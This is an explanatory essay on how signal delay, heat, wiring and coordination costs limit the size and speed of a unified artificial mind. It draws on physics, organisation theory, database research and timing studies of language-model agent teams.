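Ordinary computers constantly discard information. For example, an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Conventional computers release around a hundred million times as much. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) shows that a large computer of this kind can sustain a rate of computing proportional only to R², where R is its radius. In effect, only an outer shell computes, and the inside can hold little more than memory.

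Reversible computers avoid discarding information, so they can in principle produce much less heat per step. They still produce some, and Earley proves that their maximum computing rate grows as R^(5/2), which is faster than R² but slower than the R³ that the volume would allow.

Because R = cT/2, the computing power that can contribute to an answer grows as T² for ordinary hardware and T^(5/2) for reversible hardware. Doubling the deadline multiplies this power by four or 5.7, respectively, rather than by eight. *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011) derives the same square law from the size and power needs of the network that connects the processors.

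These limits apply to sustained operation. A machine could exceed them briefly if it were allowed to heat up, so the T-cubed bound might still be the relevant one for a single urgent decision. The square law is the better guide for a mind that thinks continuously.

### Giving a larger mind the brain's delay ratio

A bound on the number of helpers does not determine how much delay a mind can tolerate and still work as one. The human brain offers a benchmark, since it works as a single mind despite slow internal signals. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist (not the Sandberg of the Lipton–Sandberg bound), applies the delay ratio to the brain in a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A "Jupiter brain" is a hypothetical planet-sized computer.

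In a sphere of radius R, a signal travelling at the speed of light, c, takes at most 2R/c to get from one point to another. The average delay between two random points is 36R/35c, or about half as long. In the human brain, signals take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds to arrive, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, which makes a cycle of 10 milliseconds. Sandberg puts the brain's ratio of signal delay to cycle time at between 0.1 and 10. If a mind needs a ratio near one, a planet-sized mind with a radius of 6,000 kilometres can run 25 cycles per second, each lasting 0.04 seconds.

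The brain works even though its longest delays last ten cycles of 10 milliseconds each. The table compares the brain's cycle time with those of larger minds, first assuming that their longest delays also last ten cycles, then applying a stricter limit of one cycle.

| Width of the mind | Light crosses it in | Cycle time at a ratio of 10 | Speed compared with a brain, ratio of 10 | Speed compared with a brain, ratio of 1 |
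|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room (5 m) | 17 nanoseconds | 1.7 nanoseconds | 6 million times faster | 600,000 times faster |
| Data centre (1 km) | 3.3 microseconds | 0.33 microseconds | 30,000 times faster | 3,000 times faster |
| Earth (12,700 km) | 42 milliseconds | 4.2 milliseconds | 2.4 times faster | 4 times slower |
| Earth's orbit (300 million km) | 17 minutes | 100 seconds | 10,000 times slower | 100,000 times slower |

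On these figures, an Earth-sized mind need not be slower than a brain. Even if its signals had to travel around the surface through glass fibre, the longest trip would take about 100 milliseconds, the same as the slowest signals in a human head. A mind as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to be slower than a brain, and so would the star-sized swarms that the Dyson Minds workshop considered.

Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reaches similar sizes by a different argument in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018). He starts from the theory that the brain combines information from distant regions through rhythmic activity, with slower rhythms for larger areas. He reasons that two neurons can belong to the same synchronised group only if a signal can travel between them within one period of the rhythm. The group's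 maximum width is therefore v/f, where v is the signal speed and f is the frequency. With signals at light speed, a machine the size of a large data centre could integrate information a million times a second. A machine covering the Earth could integrate it 4 times a second, a frequency at which the human cortex also integrates information.

Shainline tests his formula on the human cortex and gets 19 billion neurons, close to the actual 16 billion. This match supports the formula less than it appears to, because he derives the size of a neuron from the area of the cortex and the number of neurons in it. The test therefore only compares the distance a signal covers in one period with the width of the cortex. At 2 metres per second and 6 cycles per second, the signal covers 33 centimetres, and the cortex laid flat is about 31 centimetres across. But the rhythm ranges from 4 to 8 cycles per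 second, which gives distances from 25 to 50 centimetres. Still, the formula gets the order of magnitude right, which suggests that the brain is about as large as its slow signals allow.

He also considers computers spread across an asteroid belt. He thinks they would be separate minds, exchanging messages much as people talk to each other, because signals between them would take seconds or longer while each ran thousands or millions of cycles per second.

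A small computer can still have a high delay ratio. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as physics permits, and measures how parallel it is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time it takes to flip a bit. The ratio is about 10 billion, which is higher than for a 3-gigahertz machine stretching from the Earth to the Moon. Lloyd finds that compressing the computer makes it more serial, though only a black hole would be entirely serial. The one-litre computer is far from anything an engineer could build, since even with one error in ten billion operations it would have to give off about as much power as the Sun.

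### "Zeus", a planet made of cables

Sandberg's formulas leave out wiring, which he says is likely to matter if everything has to connect to everything else. He had already included wiring in an earlier design for a planet-sized computer called Zeus. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) describes Zeus as a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Reversible circuits and molecular memory make up its outermost layer, which is only 1.35 kilometres thick, and almost everything beneath it is optical cable. A shield around the sphere blocks radiation and carries radiators that remove heat, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the energy.

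Sandberg named this layout the cortex model because the human brain also has its processing cells in a thin outer sheet, with cabling underneath. In Zeus, the cables fill more than 99.9% of the volume, even though they don't link every processor to every other. They form a "small-world" network, in which most links are short and about 1% are long, so a message between any two processors needs only a few hops.

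Existing chips show the same tendency on a much smaller scale. Markov reports that wiring accounts for most of the volume and delay in modern integrated circuits, and that between 50% and 80% of the gates in high-performance chips are repeaters, which only pass signals along. Electrical signals also travel through on-chip wires much more slowly than light, so they can't cross a chip in one clock cycle, though light could.

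Even with the space taken up by cables, Zeus's computing layer has about the same volume as all the Earth's oceans. Light crosses the sphere in 60 milliseconds. If the ratio of crossing time to cycle time is 10, as in the brain, Zeus's cycle could be 6 milliseconds, a little shorter than a neuron's. The cables prevent Zeus from having thousands of times as many processors in the same space, but they don't make it slower than a brain or break it into separate minds. Because increasing the radius of a machine like Zeus mostly adds cable, the T-cubed bound can't be read simply as describing a ball packed with processors.

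### How small must a fast mind be?

An Earth-sized mind that thinks only as fast as a brain would give up speed, the main advantage of electronic hardware. In 2011 the writer Jacob Cannell argued that minds would instead become small and fast. He estimated that the brain goes through about 1,000 basic cycles per second. Brain-like circuits that needed the same number of cycles for the same thought but ran at a billion cycles per second would think a million times faster than a person. A more efficient design that needed only 100 cycles and ran at 100 billion per second would think a billion times faster.

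For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light travels 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of an airliner. Cannell concluded that such a mind could hold a real-time conversation only with others in the same building.

For a mind sped up a billionfold, Cannell wrote that light travels 300 centimetres per subjective second, which is ten times too high. Light travels 300 million metres in a second, and a billionth of that is 30 centimetres. His distance per clock cycle is also ten times too high, at 3 centimetres instead of 3 millimetres. Cannell thought the core of this mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer. Even that is too large on the corrected figure, because light would need more than a subjective second to cross a case 40 centimetres long.

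The brain's slowest signals again provide a way to set a limit. If a mind can stand internal delays of up to a tenth of a subjective second, as a brain does, then

maximum width = 30,000 km / speedup

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person can be up to 3 kilometres wide. The limit falls to 30 metres at a million times faster and 3 centimetres at a billion times faster. The correction therefore strengthens Cannell's argument.

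The rule assumes that a unified mind can tolerate a delay of at most a tenth of a subjective second, but no one knows whether that is the true limit. Brains evolved without light-speed signals, and an artificial mind might be designed to handle long delays better. If it could tolerate a full subjective second, every width would be ten times larger. However, the rule counts only the time light takes to cross the mind. Real signals also pass through switches and take indirect routes, which reduces the possible width for any given delay limit.

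The most common objection from Cannell's readers was that an AI can wait. Impatience is a human trait, and a machine that thinks a million times faster might also plan for a million times as many subjective years. This is a good reply to another of his conclusions, that fast minds would lose interest in outer space because everything there would take too long, but it is a much weaker objection to the size limit. A mind that waits a subjective day for its other half to respond loses nothing if it has a day to spare, but the two halves think separately during that day. If the mind slows down until the delay no longer matters, it becomes a large, slow mind, as the rule predicts.

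Some readers also doubted that every mind would want to run at top speed. An AI could run some parts fast and others slowly. Sandberg similarly says that the universe could move at a convenient pace for a whole civilisation even if it seemed frozen to the individual members.

Another objection was that Cannell had failed to separate latency from bandwidth. He does treat both as problems that grow with a mind's speed. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a link that carries a gigabyte per second seems to carry a kilobyte per second, and light seems to travel at 300 metres per second. But adding fibre increases bandwidth without reducing latency. Cannell estimates that sending a complete mind of 10¹⁴ bytes through all the transatlantic fibre of 2011 would take ten seconds, which is about 300 years to a mind sped up a billionfold. Ten times as much fibre would cut this to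 30 years, but no amount would shorten the 28 milliseconds that a signal needs to get from London to New York, which is more than ten months to the same mind.

Whether bandwidth or delay matters more depends on the kind of thinking. Learning from another mind's accumulated experience mostly takes bandwidth, and a distant part can contribute plenty of experience. A chain of thought that passes back and forth between two places is held up by the full delay at every exchange. The reader who raised the objection suspected that consciousness might be essentially serial and so be subject to the same delays. If so, a mind split between the Earth and Jupiter's moons would not be a single consciousness. That is speculation, but the delay slows any step-by-step reasoning carried out between distant places, conscious or not.

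Electronic markets already show, on a small scale, how distance limits fast decisions. Machines trade so quickly that prices can change before a message has travelled more than a few kilometres. A machine further away can still trade, but it can't take part in the fastest decisions.

### Where heat and energy bind first

All the widths so far assume that the hardware can run at the required speed without melting. Sandberg's blog post includes a formula for a ball that cools only by radiating heat into space:

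R = 3σT⁴/P

In this formula, T is the highest temperature the ball can withstand, P is the heat it produces per cubic metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. No molecular material stays solid above 3,600 kelvin. At that temperature, a ball that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, Sandberg's figure for packed processors, can have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the maximum is 2 kilometres. These limits are generous because they assume such a high temperature, and the maximum radius grows with the fourth power of temperature. At human body temperature, the maximum for a ball with the brain's power density is 11 centimetres.

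Heat limits the size of both balls before signal delay does. Light crosses the 29-centimetre ball in about 2 nanoseconds, or six cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor, so its delay ratio is still within the brain's range when it reaches the heat limit. The 2-kilometre ball of brain-like material is even further from its delay limit, since light crosses it in about a thousandth of a neuron's cycle.

Pumping coolant through the interior helps, but the pipes take up room. Sandberg finds that the volume left for computing then grows as R², in line with Earley's result. He assumes that coolant removes 100,000 watts per square metre of pipe, in which case brain-like hardware fills the equivalent of a shell 7 metres thick, however large the sphere is. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that a solid computer the size of Jupiter would waste most of its energy pumping coolant against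 friction.

Heat and delay also interact, because the easiest way to cool a machine is to spread it out, which lengthens every signal path. Slowing it down also cools it. In Sandberg's model of reversible circuits, running at 3% of full speed reduces the heat a thousandfold, so the ball can have a thousand times the radius and do about 30 million times as much computing in total. But its cycle time grows only about 30 times, so its delay ratio is about 30 times higher and it is less tightly connected. Sandberg concludes that any planet-sized system would either be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

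The speed of a mind may be limited by how much power can fit within its maximum width. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Suppose an artificial mind does as much computing per subjective second as a brain and uses the same energy for it. Its power then rises in proportion to its speed, while its maximum width falls.

| Speed compared with a human | Maximum width | Power | Heat through each square metre of surface |
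|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 3 km | 200 kilowatts | 0.007 watts |
| 1 million times | 30 m | 20 megawatts | 7 kilowatts |
| 1 billion times | 3 cm | 20 gigawatts | 7 trillion watts |

Heat per square metre grows as the cube of the mind's speed. Sandberg puts current processors at just under 100 watts per square centimetre, or a million watts per square metre. On these assumptions, a mind reaches that heat density at about 5 million times human speed, when it is 6 metres wide and uses 100 megawatts. Delay is the tighter limit on size below that speed, and heat is the tighter limit above it, where a mind that spread out to cool down would exceed the brain's delay ratio.

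If the hardware used a thousand times as much energy as the brain for the same computation, the crossover would fall only by a factor of ten, to about 500,000 times human speed. A mind running at that speed would need 10 gigawatts, so its owner would probably run short of electricity before reaching either limit. The same applies to a mind that does far more computing per subjective second than a brain, as a superintelligence may well do.

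The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". A speedup of tens of thousands of times looks easy, and a million looks feasible in a building of modest size. A billion is much harder, because a 3-centimetre mind at that speed would have to use about one seven-millionth of the energy a brain uses per thought to keep its heat down to a million watts per square metre. By Shainline's figures, the human cortex has 160 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each handles a few signals a second, the brain uses very roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal. One seven-millionth of that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Reversible hardware could use less, but it saves energy by running slowly, and this mind would have to run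 a billion times faster than a brain.

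## Can hierarchy, local autonomy and slack get round the limits?

The size limits on a fast mind apply to thinking that needs all the mind's parts at once. In a company with offices on five continents, the branches handle most business alone, and head office deals with the rest at its own pace. A large artificial mind could likewise consist of many units that are each small enough to think quickly and that mostly work independently. How well this works depends on how often the units have to wait for one another.

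### Hierarchy keeps most messages short

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the classic reason to expect that most exchanges can stay local. *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to match. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost independently. Over several days the other rooms matter, but one temperature reading from each is enough to predict what will happen.

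A mind with this structure would exchange details between neighbouring parts and send only summaries further away. Simon thought that most complex systems in nature and society, from molecules to firms, had this structure because most things are only weakly connected to most other things. If he was right, a mind could divide many of its problems where those connections are weak.

Dividing a problem into parts that can be checked separately can save an enormous amount of work. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a burglar needs about 500 tries, and ten burglars could each work on one dial without communicating. Without the clicks, nobody can tell whether one dial is right until all ten are, and opening the safe takes about fifty billion billion tries.

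Thinking itself may not divide so neatly. When Takahashi set out his scenarios, he noted that nobody had tested whether a nearly decomposable design could reach human-level intelligence.

### The top of a hierarchy works from old information

The economist Radner, in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision. Suppose a firm has to add up 1,024 branch reports. One clerk needs 1,023 additions, one after another. In a hierarchy, 512 clerks each add a pair of reports, 256 then add pairs of results, and so on, so the total is ready after ten rounds. More clerks would not speed this up if each can add only two numbers at a time.

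Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, ask how such delays affect the best size for a firm. Their firm has to forecast the total demand from many sales offices while demand keeps changing. Having each division copy a small firm's methods doesn't ensure that a large firm does as well as several small ones. Each division would have only its own forecast, so somebody would have to add the forecasts together, and the total would rest on older figures than a small firm would use.

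Size also has advantages, since data from one market can help predict another. Van Zandt and Radner prove that larger firms do better in some cases despite the delay, because a firm can combine recent data from some markets with older data from others. An organisation that works continuously therefore has no single delay, as van Zandt (1999) observes in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*.

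A later draft, Van Zandt (2002), *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, puts a value on each level. Each office in a hierarchy divides a budget among the offices below it, down to the "shops" at the bottom. An office's information is worth

v = σ²(s − 1)b^L

where s is the number of its direct subordinates, σ² measures how much conditions vary, and L is the age of the information. The number b lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when conditions change more slowly. L grows with every tier and with the logarithm of the number of shops below, so the top office has the oldest information. Extra tiers also force it to issue its budgets earlier, because they take longer to reach the bottom.

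If managers cost nothing, the hierarchy has no maximum size. A new top office leaves the offices below it working as before, and even its old information is worth a little. If managers cost anything, the number of shops, n, has a ceiling:

n < W^(1/log b)

Here W is the cost of managing one subordinate divided by σ². If W is 0.1, the ceiling is about 3 billion shops when b is 0.9, 30,000 when b is 0.8, and 28 when b is 0.5. Above the ceiling, the top office costs more than its information is worth.

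The model measures time in managers' working steps, so b depends on how much the world changes while a manager thinks. Faster managers have the same effect as a slower world, and both favour larger and more centralised organisations. A fast mind dealing only with human affairs would see very little change during each step, and could benefit from a very large hierarchy. If its rivals were equally fast, its surroundings would change faster too. Van Zandt makes this point about information technology, which speeds up a firm's managers but also its competitors.

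His formula counts delays from processing information, not from distance. The processing delay grows with the logarithm of the system's size, so a thousandfold increase in size adds only a fixed amount to it, but multiplies the time a signal needs to cross a solid block of processors by ten. The top level of a physically large mind would therefore have even more outdated information than his formula implies.

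The top level of a hierarchy can still be useful if it handles matters that change slowly. If a report loses half its value every second, a ten-second-old report has about a thousandth of its original value. A top level that receives reports that late would be bad at directing a fight, but it could still set goals and long-term budgets. Senior executives work in much the same way, and Simon notes that people generally believe planning horizons lengthen towards the top of an organisation.

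### Acting without asking

The easiest way to give a unit local autonomy is to store the information it needs nearby. A unit with its own copy of the laws of physics, the maps and the mind's long-term goals doesn't need to fetch them from elsewhere, since they hardly ever change. But a stored copy of a rival's position soon becomes useless because the rival moves.

For matters that do change, the units can follow policies fixed in advance. A policy specifies what a unit does after every sequence of observations it might make. With the right policies, units can work together without sending messages, even though each sees something different.

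*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that finding the best policies for agents that share a goal but make different observations is extremely hard. Even with two agents and a planner who knows the probability of every outcome in advance, the problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

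Part of the reason is the number of possible policies. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation at each of ten steps, it can encounter 2,046 different histories. With two possible actions after each, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to choose from, a number with 616 digits. The best choice also depends on the other agent's policy, which responds to observations the first agent cannot see.

This is a worst-case result about finding optimal policies, so it does not rule out finding good ones. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem and gives algorithms that solve some useful ones optimally in polynomial time. It also finds that communication between agents can improve their performance but does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class it studies. A mind could also work out its policies long before it needs them.

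Identical copies also reach the same decision without exchanging a message, however far apart they are, if they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. They can even make the same random choice if they carry the same list of random numbers.

People can do something similar. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 that matches a stranger's, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in more than 20 language models, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random guessing scores about 1. When asked to coordinate, a group of Llama models averaged 2.50 on the Nottingham questions, while the human participants averaged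 2.18. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time.

One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to take the first option listed, and often gave the reason that another model would probably do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the options, so the first one varied. More reasoning did not improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse, but a better instruction could help a great deal. When told to pick the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, and matched at least 95% of the time in two of the question's three versions.

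These were not identical copies with identical inputs, so the scores probably understate what real copies could do. The shuffled lists still illustrate the main weakness of silent coordination: the same rule gives different answers when the inputs differ. Distant copies receive different inputs whenever something has just happened near one of them, so without communicating they can agree only about what they both already know.

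Copies with synchronised clocks and reliable links could get round this by waiting to use any news until every copy should have received it. They would then always have the same inputs and make the same decisions, but they would be acting on information at least as old as the longest message delay.

### Slack, and a mind around a black hole

Many decisions leave plenty of time for distant units to consult each other. A round trip to the far side of the Earth through fibre takes about 200 milliseconds, which is 2.3 subjective days for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. But if a cargo ship needs a new course within the hour, the mind has time for about 18,000 round trips. Its units can work on other questions while they wait.

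The Dyson Minds workshop considered far longer delays, from minutes around a star to years around a large black hole. About 25 people met at MIT in June 2025 to discuss giant artificial minds powered by matter falling into black holes, and Curtis and colleagues described the workshop in an April 2026 report. In one example, a swarm of computers surrounds a black hole of ten million solar masses at a distance of one parsec, and a signal takes about 3.3 years to travel from the centre to the edge.

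They concluded that such a mind would probably never be tightly synchronised, so its designers should make it work without tight synchronisation. Under their rule, "map locally, reduce rarely", each node does as much as possible with its neighbours, and the swarm combines results only when it has to. In evolutionary search, for example, each region develops its own solutions, and regions exchange the best ones when their orbits bring them close together. The search continues even if some nodes fail.

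The swarm would have several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would run the equipment that collects energy and sheds heat, a few coordinators would manage each ring of computers, and a slow global layer would keep the whole swarm coherent, if coherence mattered to the mind. The slower layers could shape the goals and incentives of the faster ones without directing each action.

Bulk data could travel by physical courier. A link that carries a few gigabits per second would need roughly 30,000 years to send a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), about as long as a courier would take to complete one orbit at one parsec. For larger amounts, shipping the data is faster than transmitting it. Couriers are much slower than light, so urgent messages would still go by radio or laser.

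Nobody has tested these design sketches. They give good reason to think that a huge system could keep its parts busy despite years of delay, but not that the parts would remain one agent. Even the workshop report describes specialised submodels that rarely synchronise as a poor choice for building a single coherent mind.

### How many global decisions can a fast mind afford?

A simple model shows how rare global decisions have to be. Suppose a share f of a mind's decisions need agreement across the whole mind, which takes time D. The rest are local and take time t. If each decision has to wait for the one before, the mean time per decision is

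(1 − f)t + fD

The table sets D at 200 milliseconds and compares a mind that takes a millisecond to make each local decision with one that takes a microsecond.

| Share of decisions that are global | Mean time if t = 1 millisecond | Mean time if t = 1 microsecond | Speed advantage of the faster mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0002 milliseconds | 1.2 microseconds | 830 times |
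| 1 in 200,000 | 1.001 milliseconds | 2 microseconds | 500 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.02 milliseconds | 21 microseconds | 49 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 6 times |
| 1 in 200 | 2 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 2 times |
| 1 in 100 | 3 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10 | 21 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 1.04 times |

The mean time roughly doubles when f reaches t/D, which is 1 in 200 for the slower mind and 1 in 200,000 for the faster one. To keep waiting from adding more than about 10% to the mean time, the slower mind can make only one decision in 2,000 globally, and the faster one only one in 2 million. The formula works like Amdahl's law, with global decisions in place of the serial steps. Faster local hardware cannot bring the mean time below fD.

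Hierarchy helps by replacing most long waits with short ones. Suppose each unit of a mind can make a decision in a microsecond, but one decision in 100 needs agreement with other units. If all of those needed global agreement, the mean time per decision would be 2 milliseconds. If nearly all of them needed agreement only within one building, taking 10 microseconds, and only one decision in a million overall needed global agreement, the mean would fall to about 1.3 microseconds, making the mind about 1,500 times faster.

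Nobody has measured f for a mind, but databases offer a rough comparison. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) developed a test for whether copies of a database can each accept changes and merge them later without breaking a rule. They applied it to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates order processing. Ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination, and they found a way to run the whole benchmark without servers waiting for one another. Their prototype handled more than 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best.

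Coordination over long distances was far slower. By their calculation, servers in Virginia and Oregon that had to agree on each transaction could complete about 12 per second on the same data, and servers in eight regions around the world only about two. Order processing may not resemble thought, and the share of rules that require coordination may differ from the share of decisions that do. Still, the result suggests that careful design can make f much smaller than it first appears.

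A mind could lower f further by guessing. A unit can proceed on the answer it expects, then undo that work if the actual answer differs. If 95% of its guesses are right, only 5% of global decisions cause a delay. This works for reasoning, but not for irreversible actions.

The formula also treats f as fixed while t falls, which may be wrong. If global decisions arise from the mind's own thinking, say once in every thousand steps, a faster mind reaches them sooner and spends a larger share of its time waiting. If they arise from outside events, say once a second, the mind spends about 20% of its time waiting, whatever its speed. For a fast mind, the reply is therefore much stronger when global decisions arise from outside events than when they arise from its own reasoning.

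### When the parts still have to wait

The designer does not fully control f, because f also depends on the problem. If every part's next step depends on the latest step of every other part, f is close to 1, and each step takes about 200 milliseconds on any hardware. A hundred such steps on a planet-wide mind would take 20 seconds, or 231 subjective days at a million times human speed.

Simon's evidence that such problems are unusual may be biased, as he acknowledged. If some important complex systems are not hierarchical, people may largely have failed to notice or understand them. A superintelligence might be especially interested in those systems. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects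 are hard to predict. This matters because a unit can safely ignore a weak link only if the link stays weak.

Scarce resources cause a different problem, because two parts of a system must not spend the same unit. Quotas solve much of it. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a counter that starts at 40 and must never fall below 10. The system can give each of three sites the right to subtract 10, and each can then use its share without contacting the others. A site's records may not yet include rights transferred to it, but they always include what it has spent or given away. The records can therefore understate its remaining share but never overstate it, so a site with outdated records still cannot overspend.

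A local share can be too small for what a site needs to do. In one example, three sites have 5, 7 and 8 rights left. The first site cannot subtract 6 on its own, even though 20 remain in total, so it must refuse or obtain more rights from another site. Quotas also help little with something indivisible. The mind can assign a unique machine to one unit in advance, but it cannot let two distant units each use the machine whenever they like.

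Fixed policies and silent agreement between copies work less well when something unforeseen happens. Each unit could be extremely intelligent and might respond well, but other units would not yet know what had happened and could meanwhile do something that conflicted with its response. Units could agree in advance to take only reversible actions after a surprise until they had consulted one another. This would prevent many conflicts, but it would delay irreversible actions when speed might matter most.

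Rivals can take away slack by forcing a decision before a round trip is over. Takahashi considers an agent that stations copies of itself in distant places and has them act on predictions. He argues that to keep an advantage, the agent must predict further ahead than its opponent's response time and the communication delays. For many problems, the computing required grows steeply with problem size. If each further step of prediction doubled the work, a thousand times as much computing would allow only about ten more steps, while a rival that acts once a microsecond takes 200,000 steps in 200 milliseconds.

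The agent's local copy can still respond to what it sees, but for the first 200 milliseconds it gets no help from the far side of the Earth. A rival could also make global decisions common rather than rare by simultaneously attacking two places that draw on the same reserve for their defence. For the microsecond mind in the table, increasing f from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the mean decision time from 1.2 to about 200 microseconds. The mind could let its parts act without waiting for each other, but they might then take conflicting actions that it could not undo.

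## How much faster do AI systems get when more agents work in parallel?

Nobody has measured how often the parts of a superintelligence would have to wait for one another, but researchers have begun to time teams of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works on a task in a loop, running commands and reading the results until it finishes. These teams are small and slow compared with a planet-sized mind, but they must also divide work and share information.

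Researchers can measure the effect of adding agents either by timing teams of different sizes on the same job, which gives a speedup, or by fixing the time or computing budget and comparing scores. Most studies compare scores, which shows whether extra agents help but not how much sooner they would finish a job.

### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct timing experiment. Teams of one to five agents worked on three programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a library for drawing graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one function in its own file. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

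Each project came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, two subtasks formed a chain, with the second needing the result of the first, and the other 18 were independent. The mixed version had a chain of 10 subtasks, and the highly serial version had a chain of 16. In the first experiment, a program assigned all the subtasks before the run and gave each chain to a single agent. The researchers ran every combination five times.

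The speedups on the three versions followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts. The median speedup was 2.19 on the highly parallel projects, and the mean was 1.13 on the highly serial ones. Teams on the highly serial projects also used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and they determine the cost). Even on the highly parallel projects, the teams' speedups fell significantly short of the maximum under Amdahl's law. This was mainly due to the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams, since the Claude teams' shortfall was not significant.

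### The critical path

Amdahl's law slightly underestimates the speedup for projects like these, because it assumes that the other workers stop while one does the serial part. In the mixed version, one agent can work through the chain of 10 while another writes the 10 independent functions. If all the functions take equally long, two agents can finish in half the time, but the law predicts a speedup of only 1.33.

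The critical path of a project is the longest chain of steps, measured in time, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Let L be the length of this chain, W the total amount of work and n the number of agents. If communication takes no time, the time T to finish the project satisfies

max(L, W/n) ≤ T ≤ L + (W − L)/n

The left side holds because extra agents cannot shorten the chain, and n agents can do at most n hours of work in an hour. The right side, which goes back to Ronald Graham's work on scheduling in the 1960s, holds if no agent sits idle while a step is ready to start. At any moment, either all the agents are busy, or every ready step is under way and the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The second case can last for a total time of at most L.

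Dividing W by the right side gives Amdahl's formula, with L/W as the serial fraction. For such a project, Amdahl's law therefore gives a speedup that sensible scheduling guarantees when communication is free, and the maximum speedup can be up to twice as high. The table compares the guaranteed and maximum speedups for five agents and equally long subtasks.

| Version | Critical path | Speedup by Amdahl's law | Ceiling |
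|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 subtasks | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 subtasks | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 subtasks | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell short of even the lower figure on the highly parallel projects. They must have lost time to uneven workloads, slow replies or communication, because the order of the steps cannot explain the shortfall.

Larger tasks have more complicated dependencies. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates such tasks as graphs in which each step can start only after the steps it builds on have finished. Chai fitted the graphs to two real searches for better training recipes, one for a language model and one for an image generator. Each step in these searches is a new recipe that modifies an earlier one or combines several. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready to start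 whenever another agent runs out of steps it can do.

A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. A step takes one unit of time in the first layer, rising steadily to 10 units in the deepest. A chain from the first layer to the last takes about 94 units, and all 723 steps together take roughly 3,000, so no number of agents could complete the graph more than about 32 times faster than one agent. If communication is free and no agent idles needlessly, the guaranteed speedup is about 8 for 10 agents, 24 for 100 and 31 for 1,000, so the last 900 agents would add very little.

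A swarm searching only for the best recipe could skip much of the graph, but it would still have to work through the long chain. In the real search for a language-model recipe, the best one was 94% of the way down. Extra agents let a swarm try more branches at each level, which helps because most changes near the bottom make a recipe worse, but the swarm must still finish the levels above before it can reach the bottom.

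### Teams that organise themselves

In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks and send each other messages. The median speedup across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team took longer than one agent working alone. Even 0.88 probably overstates the speedup, because the analysis left out runs that hit the limit on the number of rounds. The researchers had to repeat such runs 91 times, all in this experiment.

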